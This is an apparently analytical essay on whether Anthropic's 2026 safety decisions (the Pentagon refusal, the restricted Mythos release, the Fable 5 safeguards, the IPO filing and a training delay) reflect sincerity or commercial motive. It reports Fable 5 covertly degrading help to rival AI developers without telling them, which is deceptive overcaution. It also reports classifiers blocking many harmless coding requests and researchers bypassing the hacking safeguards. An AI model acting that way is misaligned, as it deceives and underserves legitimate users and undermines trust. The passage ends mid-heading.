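He may have doubted that the government would carry out its threat. He called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one implied that Claude was a danger and another that it was essential to national security. Anthropic also had a top-secret security clearance and, by its own account, had heard only praise for Claude's performance. If its managers thought there was a 10% chance of losing $3 billion in revenue and otherwise expected to lose $150 million, the expected loss was $435 million, or the annual payments of about 1.8 million subscribers.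 Nobody could have counted on that many people signing up because of a dispute over a military contract.

Accepting the terms might not have saved Anthropic. The government later told the court that it feared Anthropic could secretly alter Claude regardless of the contract. Lin took this as a concession that the company could not have escaped punishment by agreeing on 27 February. If so, the refusal itself lost Anthropic less than the totals suggest. But Amodei did not know this when he decided, and Hegseth had told him that accepting would avert the designation.

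### Principle, publicity or misjudgement

The private emails support the view that Anthropic acted on principle. From December to March, Amodei gave the Pentagon much the same reasons that he gave the public. These emails are unlike OpenAI's early ones, in which the founders discussed recruitment among themselves. However, Amodei was writing to the other side in a negotiation, and Anthropic's internal discussions before the refusal remain private.

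Michael took the opposite view. His memo accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for "public relations", and mass surveillance and killer robots are indeed unpopular causes for any opponent to defend. Amodei had published an essay on both subjects in January and discussed them with the *New York Times* on 12 February. In an angry message to staff after the ban, later leaked, he noted that Claude had reached second place in the App Store and worried about whether OpenAI's employees would believe their company's account of its deal. He clearly understood the benefits of refusing once they arrived, but the message does not show that he expected them beforehand, and he soon took less advantage of them. On 5 March he apologised for the message's tone and offered the military Claude at nominal cost while it found a replacement.

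Anthropic may also have misjudged the government. Its conciliatory statement that day suggests it had expected a compromise, and Michael's email shows that one still seemed possible. But a misjudgement can explain only the first decision, because Anthropic kept its limits after the designation, when it knew the consequences, and again after it lost in the D.C. Circuit. By then, however, Lin had removed many of those consequences, and giving in would have looked worse to customers and employees than accepting the terms at the start.

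The three explanations can all be partly true. Anthropic probably believed in the two limits, expected some credit for defending them and underestimated the punishment. The limits were only partly about AI safety. The one on weapons concerned Claude's reliability, but the one on surveillance was mainly about civil liberties and would matter even if Claude worked perfectly.

The other developers' choices suggest how a commercial company would have acted. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI found wording that let it claim much the same limits. If 10% of commercial companies and 60% of sincere ones would have refused, the likelihood ratio is 6, and an outsider who thought there was a 50% chance that Anthropic was sincere should raise that estimate to 86%. But Anthropic had more to lose than its competitors by giving in, because its staff and customers expected it to be cautious.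 If 25% of commercial companies would have refused in that position, the ratio falls to 2.4 and the estimate to 71%.

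## The restricted release of Claude Mythos and Fable

Six weeks after refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic announced that it would not sell its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was too good at hacking. OpenAI had given a similar warning about one of its models seven years earlier, and critics called it hype.

### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could fluently continue almost any text. It published only a small version, with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Two of Anthropic's future founders took part, Amodei as a co-author of the GPT-2 paper and Jack Clark as OpenAI's policy director.

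Reporters had tried the full model before the announcement, and many headlines called it too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, who led machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hype and of spreading fear. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then two young researchers from Brown University had built their own copy using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

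OpenAI gave up very little by holding back GPT-2, because it had no product to sell, and it gained a great deal of attention. A laboratory might have made the same choice out of sincere concern or for publicity. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it offered the model only through a paid service. It said the service would bring in revenue, that few others could afford to run such a large model, and that OpenAI could cut off people who misused it. Anthropic had a similar mixture of reasons for restricting Mythos, but much more money was at stake.

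### Project Glasswing

The public first heard of Mythos at the end of March 2026, when a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic leaked details of the model (mtslive, *The Day After Mythos*). Anthropic officially announced it on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

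Anthropic said it did not plan a general release of Mythos Preview and first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. Meanwhile, it wanted the makers of important software to fix its flaws before less careful developers had similar models. Eleven organisations joined Project Glasswing at launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, and more than 40 others received access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free usage, or about $2 million each on average, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free usage ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, five times the price of Anthropic's best public model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project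 Glasswing* (2026).

Outside tests support the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it completed 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview finished this attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and finished a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI notes that the simulated networks were small and undefended, so real ones would be harder to break into.

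Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, assessed 1,752 apparent flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 91% were genuine and that 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

### What the restriction cost

Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. (Amodei later gave a figure of four months, presumably counting from when the model was ready inside the company.) If a general release would have raised Anthropic's revenue of about $30 billion a year by 5%, the nine-week delay cost about $260 million in sales, or $130 million in profit at a gross margin of 50%. The free usage would have cost about $50 million to provide at the same margin. With the donations, the total is roughly $185 million.

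The 5% is a guess. The loss could have been several times larger if businesses would have paid a lot for the best model available, or close to zero if Anthropic had no spare processors to run it on.

### Publicity

Calling a model too dangerous to sell also tells customers and investors that it is powerful. Anthropic had a particular reason to want their attention, since it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 1 June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*.

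Sceptics also doubted that Mythos was exceptional. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for Mythos. With so few attempts, the gap could easily be due to chance. If the two models were about equally dangerous, either Anthropic exaggerated the danger or OpenAI took a risk that Anthropic would not.

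But outsiders could check Anthropic's claims much more easily than OpenAI's in 2019, because a software flaw either exists or does not. *The Deferral Trap*, a paper on AI governance, points out that Anthropic also documented the model in a 244-page system card, although it was not planning to offer the model to the public. Anthropic could have published the same results and still sold the model. After the March leak, Mythos would have been in the news whatever Anthropic decided.

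The warning was also risky. Anthropic was already in court with the Trump administration when it announced that it had a tool for breaking into every major operating system. Its managers could have foreseen that officials might try to control such a model, as officials did in June.

### Scarce processors and copied models

Another theory is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to sell Mythos widely. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* lists this among several explanations and suggests that later computing deals made the June release possible. This is only speculation, but it fits some of Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic set a very high price for Mythos Preview, and in June it planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for just two weeks, then remove it until there was enough capacity to restore it.

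A capacity shortage would explain why waiting cost Anthropic little, since its processors could keep serving customers of its older models, but not why it chose partners for the importance of their software. If Anthropic had been short of capacity, it could have raised its price until demand fell, which would have earned more than giving away $100 million of usage.

Restricting access also made the model hard to copy, because the few dozen known organisations with access were unlikely to train rival models on its answers, as Anthropic had accused Chinese developers of doing with Claude. AIChief describes such copying as a threat to the leading laboratories' whole business, because it cancels the advantage they gain from heavy spending. It adds that a selective release helps their products for large companies stand out.

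Anthropic could expect this protection to be brief, since it thought many competitors would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The timing of the public release does not show how much copying mattered, because Fable 5 came with new safeguards against both hacking and copying, and Anthropic might have been waiting for either.

### Large customers and the government

The most predictable benefit was closer ties with large customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud services. The free credits gave the partners time to build Mythos into their work before they had to pay. By late May Anthropic was offering business customers Claude Security, a tool that used its public models to find and fix flaws in their code. If the 200 or so partners each later spent an extra $2 million a year, Anthropic would earn about $200 million in gross profit, slightly more than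 the estimated cost of the restriction.

Google's inclusion is harder to explain commercially, because it is a direct competitor, although Anthropic also depended on it for money and computing power.

Anthropic was also discussing the model with American officials when it announced the project, and it later said it had worked with several departments for ten weeks on an executive order about AI security. Being useful to the government was very valuable to Anthropic after the February dispute.

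Together, these benefits could have covered the cost, so Project Glasswing may have been a disguised investment. The restricted release is still some evidence of a safety motive, because OpenAI sold a model of roughly similar ability to the general public. If 50% of commercially motivated developers and 90% of sincere ones would have restricted Mythos Preview, the likelihood ratio is 1.8, and an outsider who started at even odds should put the chance that Anthropic was sincere at 64%.

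### Fable 5 and the export-control order

In June Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with a new model in two versions, which differ only in their safeguards.

| Version | Who could use it at launch | Price per million tokens, sent and produced |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | About 50 selected organisations | $25 and $125, after free credits |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Project Glasswing's partners | $10 and $50 |
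| Fable 5 (June) | The public | $10 and $50 |

When someone asks Fable 5 about hacking, biology or chemistry, separate AI systems called classifiers detect the request and pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the classifiers would catch many harmless requests. The classifiers made the product noticeably worse for some programmers. In one coding test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they interrupted about a fifth of Fable's attempts. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 83.4% for GPT-5.5, so the safeguards removed most of Anthropic's lead.

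The founder of a company that routes requests among different models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic sharply reduced the interruptions in September. The safeguards made Claude less attractive to some customers, but they also let Anthropic sell a model that it had called too dangerous to release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the change from withholding the model to selling it took less than three months.

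Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replies in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

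The Commerce Department let a small group of organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, according to Fortune (2026), and lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result "a fragile truce". Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also stopped more harmless requests. The company also promised the government early access to new models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

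Anthropic had no choice about losing the models for almost three weeks, so the loss was not a sacrifice. Outsiders can also infer little about the company's motives from its objection to the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair process set out in law. A sincere company could hold that view, but a company that wanted only its rivals restrained would also have objected. The order did make it look riskier for developers to warn about the dangers of their next models, since they now know that officials may act on those warnings.

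### Keeping customers' data

Anthropic also began storing for 30 days everything that business customers sent to the new models. Many large companies had negotiated contracts under which it kept nothing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned corporate buyers that the new rule overrode those contracts and allowed no opt-out. Anthropic said it needed the data to detect attacks spread over many requests, and promised not to train models on it. It said publicly that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers", though it was then defending its safeguards against the government and had reason to emphasize the sacrifices they required.

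Records of how companies use a model are also very valuable for improving it. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic took no step, such as storing the records with a third party, to prevent itself from using them later. He expects Anthropic to start training on them eventually unless many customers leave.

Anthropic has since relaxed its data retention requirement. In September it announced a system that monitors data stored on the customer's own infrastructure, so Anthropic would no longer hold the copy that Thompson thought it wanted. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the current model with no retention, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. This counts against the theory that Anthropic wanted the data for training, but it also means Anthropic now accepts less monitoring of some customers than it insisted on in June,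 probably because it was losing business.

### The limits on rival developers

The most controversial safeguard did not appear in the launch announcement. On 9 June readers of Fable's 319-page system card found that the model would deliberately give weaker help to people building frontier models, for example when they worked on training systems or AI chip design. Anthropic would alter the user's prompt or adjust the model's internal workings without telling the user. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

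*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected the protests. Nathan Lambert, who studies openly available models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, who had supported Anthropic in court against the Pentagon, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible within two days. Fable now passes such requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals.

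Anthropic's safety reason for the limits was to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its commercial reason would be to avoid helping competitors, and its terms of service already forbade customers to develop competing models with Claude. Either reason would justify the limits, which put little money at risk. If 0.03% of traffic brought in 0.03% of revenue, Anthropic was risking about $9 million a year, and most of the affected customers would probably have kept paying. Both a commercially motivated company and one sincerely concerned about safety would accept that risk for even a small chance of slowing a rival. The limits themselves are therefore almost no evidence of which motive Anthropic had, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

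One section of the system card calls the limits "competitive use safeguards", but this is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because the phrase could describe the use that the limits prevent. The concealment is stronger evidence, because Fable tells hackers when it has blocked a request. Anthropic could argue that people cannot evade a limit they do not notice, but that argument applies at least as well to hackers. However, a company that wanted to sabotage its competitors in secret would be unlikely to describe its method in a public document.

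### A version with only the safety benefit

Anthropic could have designed the limits to reduce the danger it described without giving itself an advantage over competitors. Its stated concern was developers without adequate safeguards, so it could have exempted those whose safeguards passed an independent inspection. It was already vetting organisations for access to Mythos's hacking abilities and planning something similar for biologists, but in June it announced no equivalent for AI developers.

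Anthropic also said that it worried about the overall pace of AI development, which its own research speeds up as much as anyone's. Under its policy, the leading company could use its best model to extend its lead, while competitors had to use a weaker one. Fortune (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposing the opposite rule. The company with the best model would not use it for frontier research, but everyone else could, so the frontier would stop advancing.

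Howard's rule would let competitors catch up, and the first to overtake Anthropic might ignore the rule. Anthropic might also sincerely believe, as Thompson thinks it does, that the world is safer if a careful company stays ahead. But anyone who believes this can justify almost any advantage for Anthropic as a safety measure, so outsiders learn more from limits that apply to Anthropic too, such as the waiting period Amodei proposed in November.

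## What Anthropic's prospectus says safety costs and earns

Until October 2026, Anthropic had explained the costs of its safety measures mostly to people it hoped to win over, such as customers, recruits and officials. In its prospectus, it had to explain them to investors, who could sue if it misled them.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the company's filing contains an important falsehood or omits a fact they needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they checked the filing carefully, but the company cannot. Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which reviews filings, has not passed judgement on the document's accuracy, and that it is a crime to claim otherwise.

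The same liability helps to explain why the filing's risk section is so long. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. A sincere company and a purely commercial one would both list the possible costs of a safety policy, so the list is weak evidence of motive.

Specific warnings reveal more about what managers expect. American courts have ruled that a company can mislead investors by describing a problem as possible when it has already happened, so companies have reason to revise their warnings as the facts change. Anthropic revised its warnings within a week, adding in an amendment of 2 November that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The definition comes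 from the company's safety policy, and meeting it could trigger extra safety rules. "Imminently" is much stronger than standard legal caution, so Anthropic's managers probably expected to reach that point soon.

### What Anthropic told investors

In prospectus passages that the technology news site Implicator highlighted, Anthropic tells investors that customers may choose it partly for its "safety-focused positioning", and that its sales could suffer disproportionately if they thought the company had lapsed on safety. It also says that delaying or limiting releases "could slow our capability gains", and that the regulation it supports could slow its growth.

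This wording gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so the prospectus doesn't forecast how much business safety will bring in. A September draft described the returns on safety investments as unclear, according to the AI-generated summary accompanying The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Still, the prospectus would make it hard for Anthropic to argue later that it never thought of safety as a selling point.

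If the warning about lapses is right, Anthropic might lose many customers by releasing a risky model, while a competitor not known for caution could do the same and lose few. Anthropic's reputation would then give it a commercial reason to stay cautious, as it did in the dispute with the Pentagon.

### What a delay could cost

More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released within the previous six months. In *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, the investor Kedrosky (2026) calls this a "rapid race against churn", in which the company must keep renewing its product.

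Revenue for the quarter was $16.96 billion, according to Rijo, up from a preliminary figure of $16.8 billion. Of that, about $13.6 billion therefore came from models that would not yet have been on sale if each had come out six months later. Anthropic would not have lost the full $13.6 billion, because many customers would have kept using its older models.

The company's growth gives a better estimate of the revenue a delay would lose. Revenue rose by 47% from the second quarter to the third, or about 3% a week. If new models produced all of this growth, and each had arrived four weeks later, third-quarter revenue would have been about 11% lower, a loss of roughly $1.9 billion. If new models produced half of the growth, the loss would have been about $1 billion. Either loss would grow if Anthropic never made up the lost time.

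The effect on profit depends on how much Anthropic could save on computing power. It cannot cancel most of its computing contracts, as Kedrosky points out, so it would keep paying for many of the processors that a delayed model would have used. But it spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term contracts, which cost much more than comparable long-term ones, and with less demand it could have rented less of this capacity. Anthropic named these contracts and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations as the main reasons for its $567 million operating loss that quarter.

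A delay could also cost Anthropic far more than a few weeks of revenue if it interrupts the company's work on using AI to build better AI. According to Mowshowitz, that work is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic's fixed bills are growing too, which will make it harder to give up sales voluntarily. Rijo puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

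At that rate Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year. A four-week delay that lost $1.9 billion in sales would pay for itself if it also secured slightly less than 3% of one year's sales at the same profit margin. That would be a lot for one decision to achieve, but it would be hard to detect in a company growing this fast.

### Whether trust in safety wins customers

In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The timing fits the idea that caution attracts customers, since Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms in February and announced in April that it would hold back Mythos.

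But the lead has simpler commercial explanations. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits it largely to Anthropic's early focus on business customers. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* attributes the success of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to its ability to reason through many steps of software development. Forrester adds that some organisations have already cut back because of the expense. A consultant told Axios that one client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Customers who care mainly about capability will compare Claude's price with that of cheaper models, whatever they think of Anthropic's safety record.

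Safety seems to play a larger role in surveys of buyers. In 2024 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which was a major investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 people who make technology decisions at American companies. As reasons for switching AI models, 46% cited security and safety, 44% cited price and 42% cited performance. These figures are too close to establish a ranking. Menlo also combined security with safety, so a respondent worried about leaked documents would have chosen the same answer as one worried about biological weapons.

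Menlo's next survey, in mid-2025, found that Anthropic had the largest share of business use of AI models, at 32%, followed by OpenAI at 25%. It also found that performance mattered more than price when companies changed models, and that only 11% had switched suppliers in the past year. Survey answers are weaker evidence than purchases, because safety is a respectable reason to give and respondents can give it without spending any money.

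Purchases after a lapse test Anthropic's warning to investors more directly. The company accidentally leaked details of Mythos in March 2026, and in June the government accused it of recklessness after researchers got around Fable's safeguards. Yet its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. By the end of September, the customers it had a year earlier had increased their spending about ninefold.

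If any customers left because of these lapses, rapid growth elsewhere hid their departure. Kedrosky notes that about 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage. Those customers could have cut their spending quickly. But the leak concerned an unreleased model, and the June dispute was about what hackers might do with Fable. A leak of customers' own documents would be more likely to alarm corporate buyers and would test their loyalty much more.

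### Safety for buyers and safety for everyone else

Morningstar analysts consider safety central to Anthropic's brand. The risks they describe in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* come from models that write code, use computers and act on users' behalf. A failure by one of these models would affect the customer directly, so reliability and data security are ordinary product qualities, like speed. Preventing a catastrophe is harder to sell, because it mostly protects people other than the customer. Even a buyer very worried about catastrophes could choose a cheaper model from another developer and still benefit from Anthropic's safeguards.

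These two kinds of safety conflicted in Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Fable, which protected other people but reduced customers' control over their own data. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic discusses Fable's data-retention problems in its prospectus, and he lists them among the likely reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter.

Growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but Mowshowitz also mentions several unpopular Claude models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and a possible seasonal dip. The revenue figures don't show how much of the slowdown came from the storage rule. Anthropic's decision to relax the rule in September is better evidence of its effect, since the company could see which customers were objecting and how much they spent.

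Experiments with other products suggest that people will pay something for either kind of protection. In a study published in 2011, Janice Tsai and three colleagues had people buy batteries and a sex toy online with their own money. People who saw clear privacy ratings for the shops tended to choose ones that better protected the buyers' own privacy, and they paid about 60 cents extra on purchases of about $15.

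Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira tested whether shoppers would also pay to benefit strangers. They added a Fair Trade label, which promises better terms for farmers, to two popular coffees in 26 American grocery stores. Sales rose by almost 10%. When the stores raised the price of the more expensive coffee by 8%, sales held steady, but a 9% increase on the cheaper one cut its sales by 30%. Some people who choose Claude for themselves may, like the buyers of the more expensive coffee, be willing to pay more to benefit strangers. A company's purchasing manager has less freedom to be generous, and must usually justify the expense by what the company gets in return.

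Buyers may also judge a company's data security by its efforts to prevent catastrophes. A bank cannot easily inspect how Anthropic protects its data, but it can read that Anthropic held back a dangerous model and conclude that the company is probably careful with data too. If many buyers reason this way, spending on catastrophe prevention brings in sales even though none would pay for it directly. A researcher could measure this effect by offering companies the same model at the same price, with the same data protection, and varying only what they learn about the developer's policy on catastrophic risks. The sales and survey figures above mix all these influences, so they are much stronger evidence of demand for reliability and data security than of demand for catastrophe prevention.

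### Whether the filing plays down the sacrifices

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" in the prospectus. In his view, the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, so it also plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly. He is comparing the filing with the company's mixed record, which he says in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) includes some real sacrifices.

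The prospectus's tone may come partly from securities law, which requires companies to disclose what could make their shares a bad investment. A company that followed that law closely would discuss a catastrophe mainly as a source of lawsuits, regulation and lost sales, however much its managers feared the catastrophe itself. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to people other than investors, and argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus about those.

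If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's managers value safety more than an investor would gather from the prospectus, and its cautious wording should not count as evidence of a commercial motive. But Anthropic would then have given recruits and investors different impressions of how much profit it would give up, and shareholders would pay for sacrifices that it had mentioned only vaguely.

Alternatively, the prospectus may be accurate and Amodei may exaggerate when he talks about forgone revenue. The risk of lawsuits gives this reading some support. Shareholders who lost money because of a long delay could argue that Anthropic had hidden its intentions, but they would have little to sue over if it sacrificed less than it had warned. Its lawyers therefore had good reason to disclose any large sacrifice that managers were already planning. But a blunt promise to put safety ahead of profit might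 have lowered the share price. A sincere company that needed the money would have had as much reason to avoid that as a commercial one, so the prospectus's mild tone is weak evidence about whether Anthropic is sincere.

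## The training delay of November 2026

Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading. It could certainly afford to wait, since it had just raised $81 billion, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei's essay described four steps:

1. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Nolan reports that it may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.
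2. It paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
3. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.
4. It is moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. Dozens of others had already moved.

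Anthropic kept selling its existing Claude models and continued smaller-scale research during the delay, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei called the measures "first steps" that Anthropic hopes to formalise. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes him describing the 14-day wait as an experiment, which means Anthropic could drop it without breaking a promise.

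The delay may not have changed Anthropic's plans much. Under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent these weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose the pause if it were a cover for racing ahead. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could also check whether it was.

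### What six weeks could cost

A training delay reduces Anthropic's sales only if it also delays the model's release, and only from the date when the model would otherwise have been released. Anthropic might make up some of the six weeks during later training and testing. Improving its misuse filters might also take longer than training the model, in which case the delay would not hold up the release at all.

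Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose the next model would raise that by 20%, at a gross margin of 50%. The cost then depends on how late the model reaches customers:

| Delay in release | Lost sales | Lost gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| Two weeks | $0.5 billion | $0.26 billion |
| Six weeks | $1.6 billion | $0.78 billion |

The 20% is a guess. If Anthropic's revenue doubles before the model is due, the losses in the table double too. Those losses also exclude revenue from customers who might switch to a competitor and stay there. A six-week delay is almost half the lead of a company that is three months ahead.

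The staff transfers may cost Anthropic more than the delay. If 100 people each cost $1 million a year, Anthropic will spend $100 million a year on work that customers may not pay for. It will also lose the improvements they would have made to its models, which could be worth far more. Nolan reports that the dozens who moved first will stay in their new roles indefinitely, whereas the training delay could end in January.

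### Two or three days

The delay will probably postpone dangerous AI capabilities by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates a median postponement of two or three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and use them in the January run, so they recover most of the lost time.

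Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. He estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would lose little during each wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

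The title of their post refers to the shorter end of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. In this model, the 14-day wait that Anthropic has taken on by itself therefore achieves less than a third as much as the one it proposes for everyone. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level, and six 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

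If Lifland is right, the delay also barely slows Anthropic's progress towards AI that improves AI, on which its business plan depends. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial". However, Lifland's estimate is about AI capabilities, and customers could still receive the next Claude six weeks late. A small effect on capabilities also doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, because his stated aims were security and alignment.

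### The share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% on the day of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45%. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that the shares had fallen as low as $73.85 the week before.

Economists use a method called an event study to separate the effect of news about a company from the movement of the whole market. They first estimate from earlier trading how the share usually moves with the market. If *R* is the share's return on a given day and *M* is the market's, the usual relationship is

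expected *R* = *α* + *β* × *M*.

Here *α* is the share's average daily return when the market is flat, and a *β* of 2 means the share tends to rise 2% when the market rises 1%. They then subtract the expected return from the actual return to get the abnormal return, and compare that with the share's ordinary daily swings to judge whether it could be due to chance.

Researchers often estimate *α* and *β* from 120 or more trading days, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only six before the announcement. If *α* was zero, the abnormal return was 14.4% with a *β* of 1 and 13.0% with a *β* of 2, so the market's rise explains little of the jump in either case.

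Chance is harder to rule out, because Anthropic's shares often moved sharply without any such announcement. They fell 8.5% on their second day of trading. On the Friday before the essay appeared, they gained 10.98% while the Nasdaq rose 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). Two days after the announcement, they rose 5.7% in the first 50 minutes of trading, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026) listed no company news that could explain it. If the standard deviation of the daily abnormal return is 8%, a rise of 14.4% is 1.8 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance.

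The rumours of an encryption breakthrough that had spread that weekend could also explain the rise. The security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks gained 11.0% and 10.2% that Monday, according to 24/7 Wall St., so investors may have been thinking about hacking more than about training schedules. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covered the essay shortly after 9 a.m. in New York, before the market opened. The opening price therefore reflected both the essay and the rumours, and no study of daily prices can separate their effects.

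Even if investors were reacting only to the essay, they might have liked any part of it: the proposed laws, the staff transfers, the pause in releases or the training delay. Or they might have concluded that a company willing to wait must be well ahead of its competitors.

The abnormal return of 14.4% was worth about $220 billion, more than three years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A six-week delay can hardly have been worth that much. By the estimate above, the delay cost at most about $0.8 billion of gross profit, or 0.05% of the company's market value, which is too small to detect in a share price that often moves by several per cent a day. The share price's movement is therefore not evidence of whether the delay paid for itself or was a sacrifice.

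### What Anthropic could expect in return

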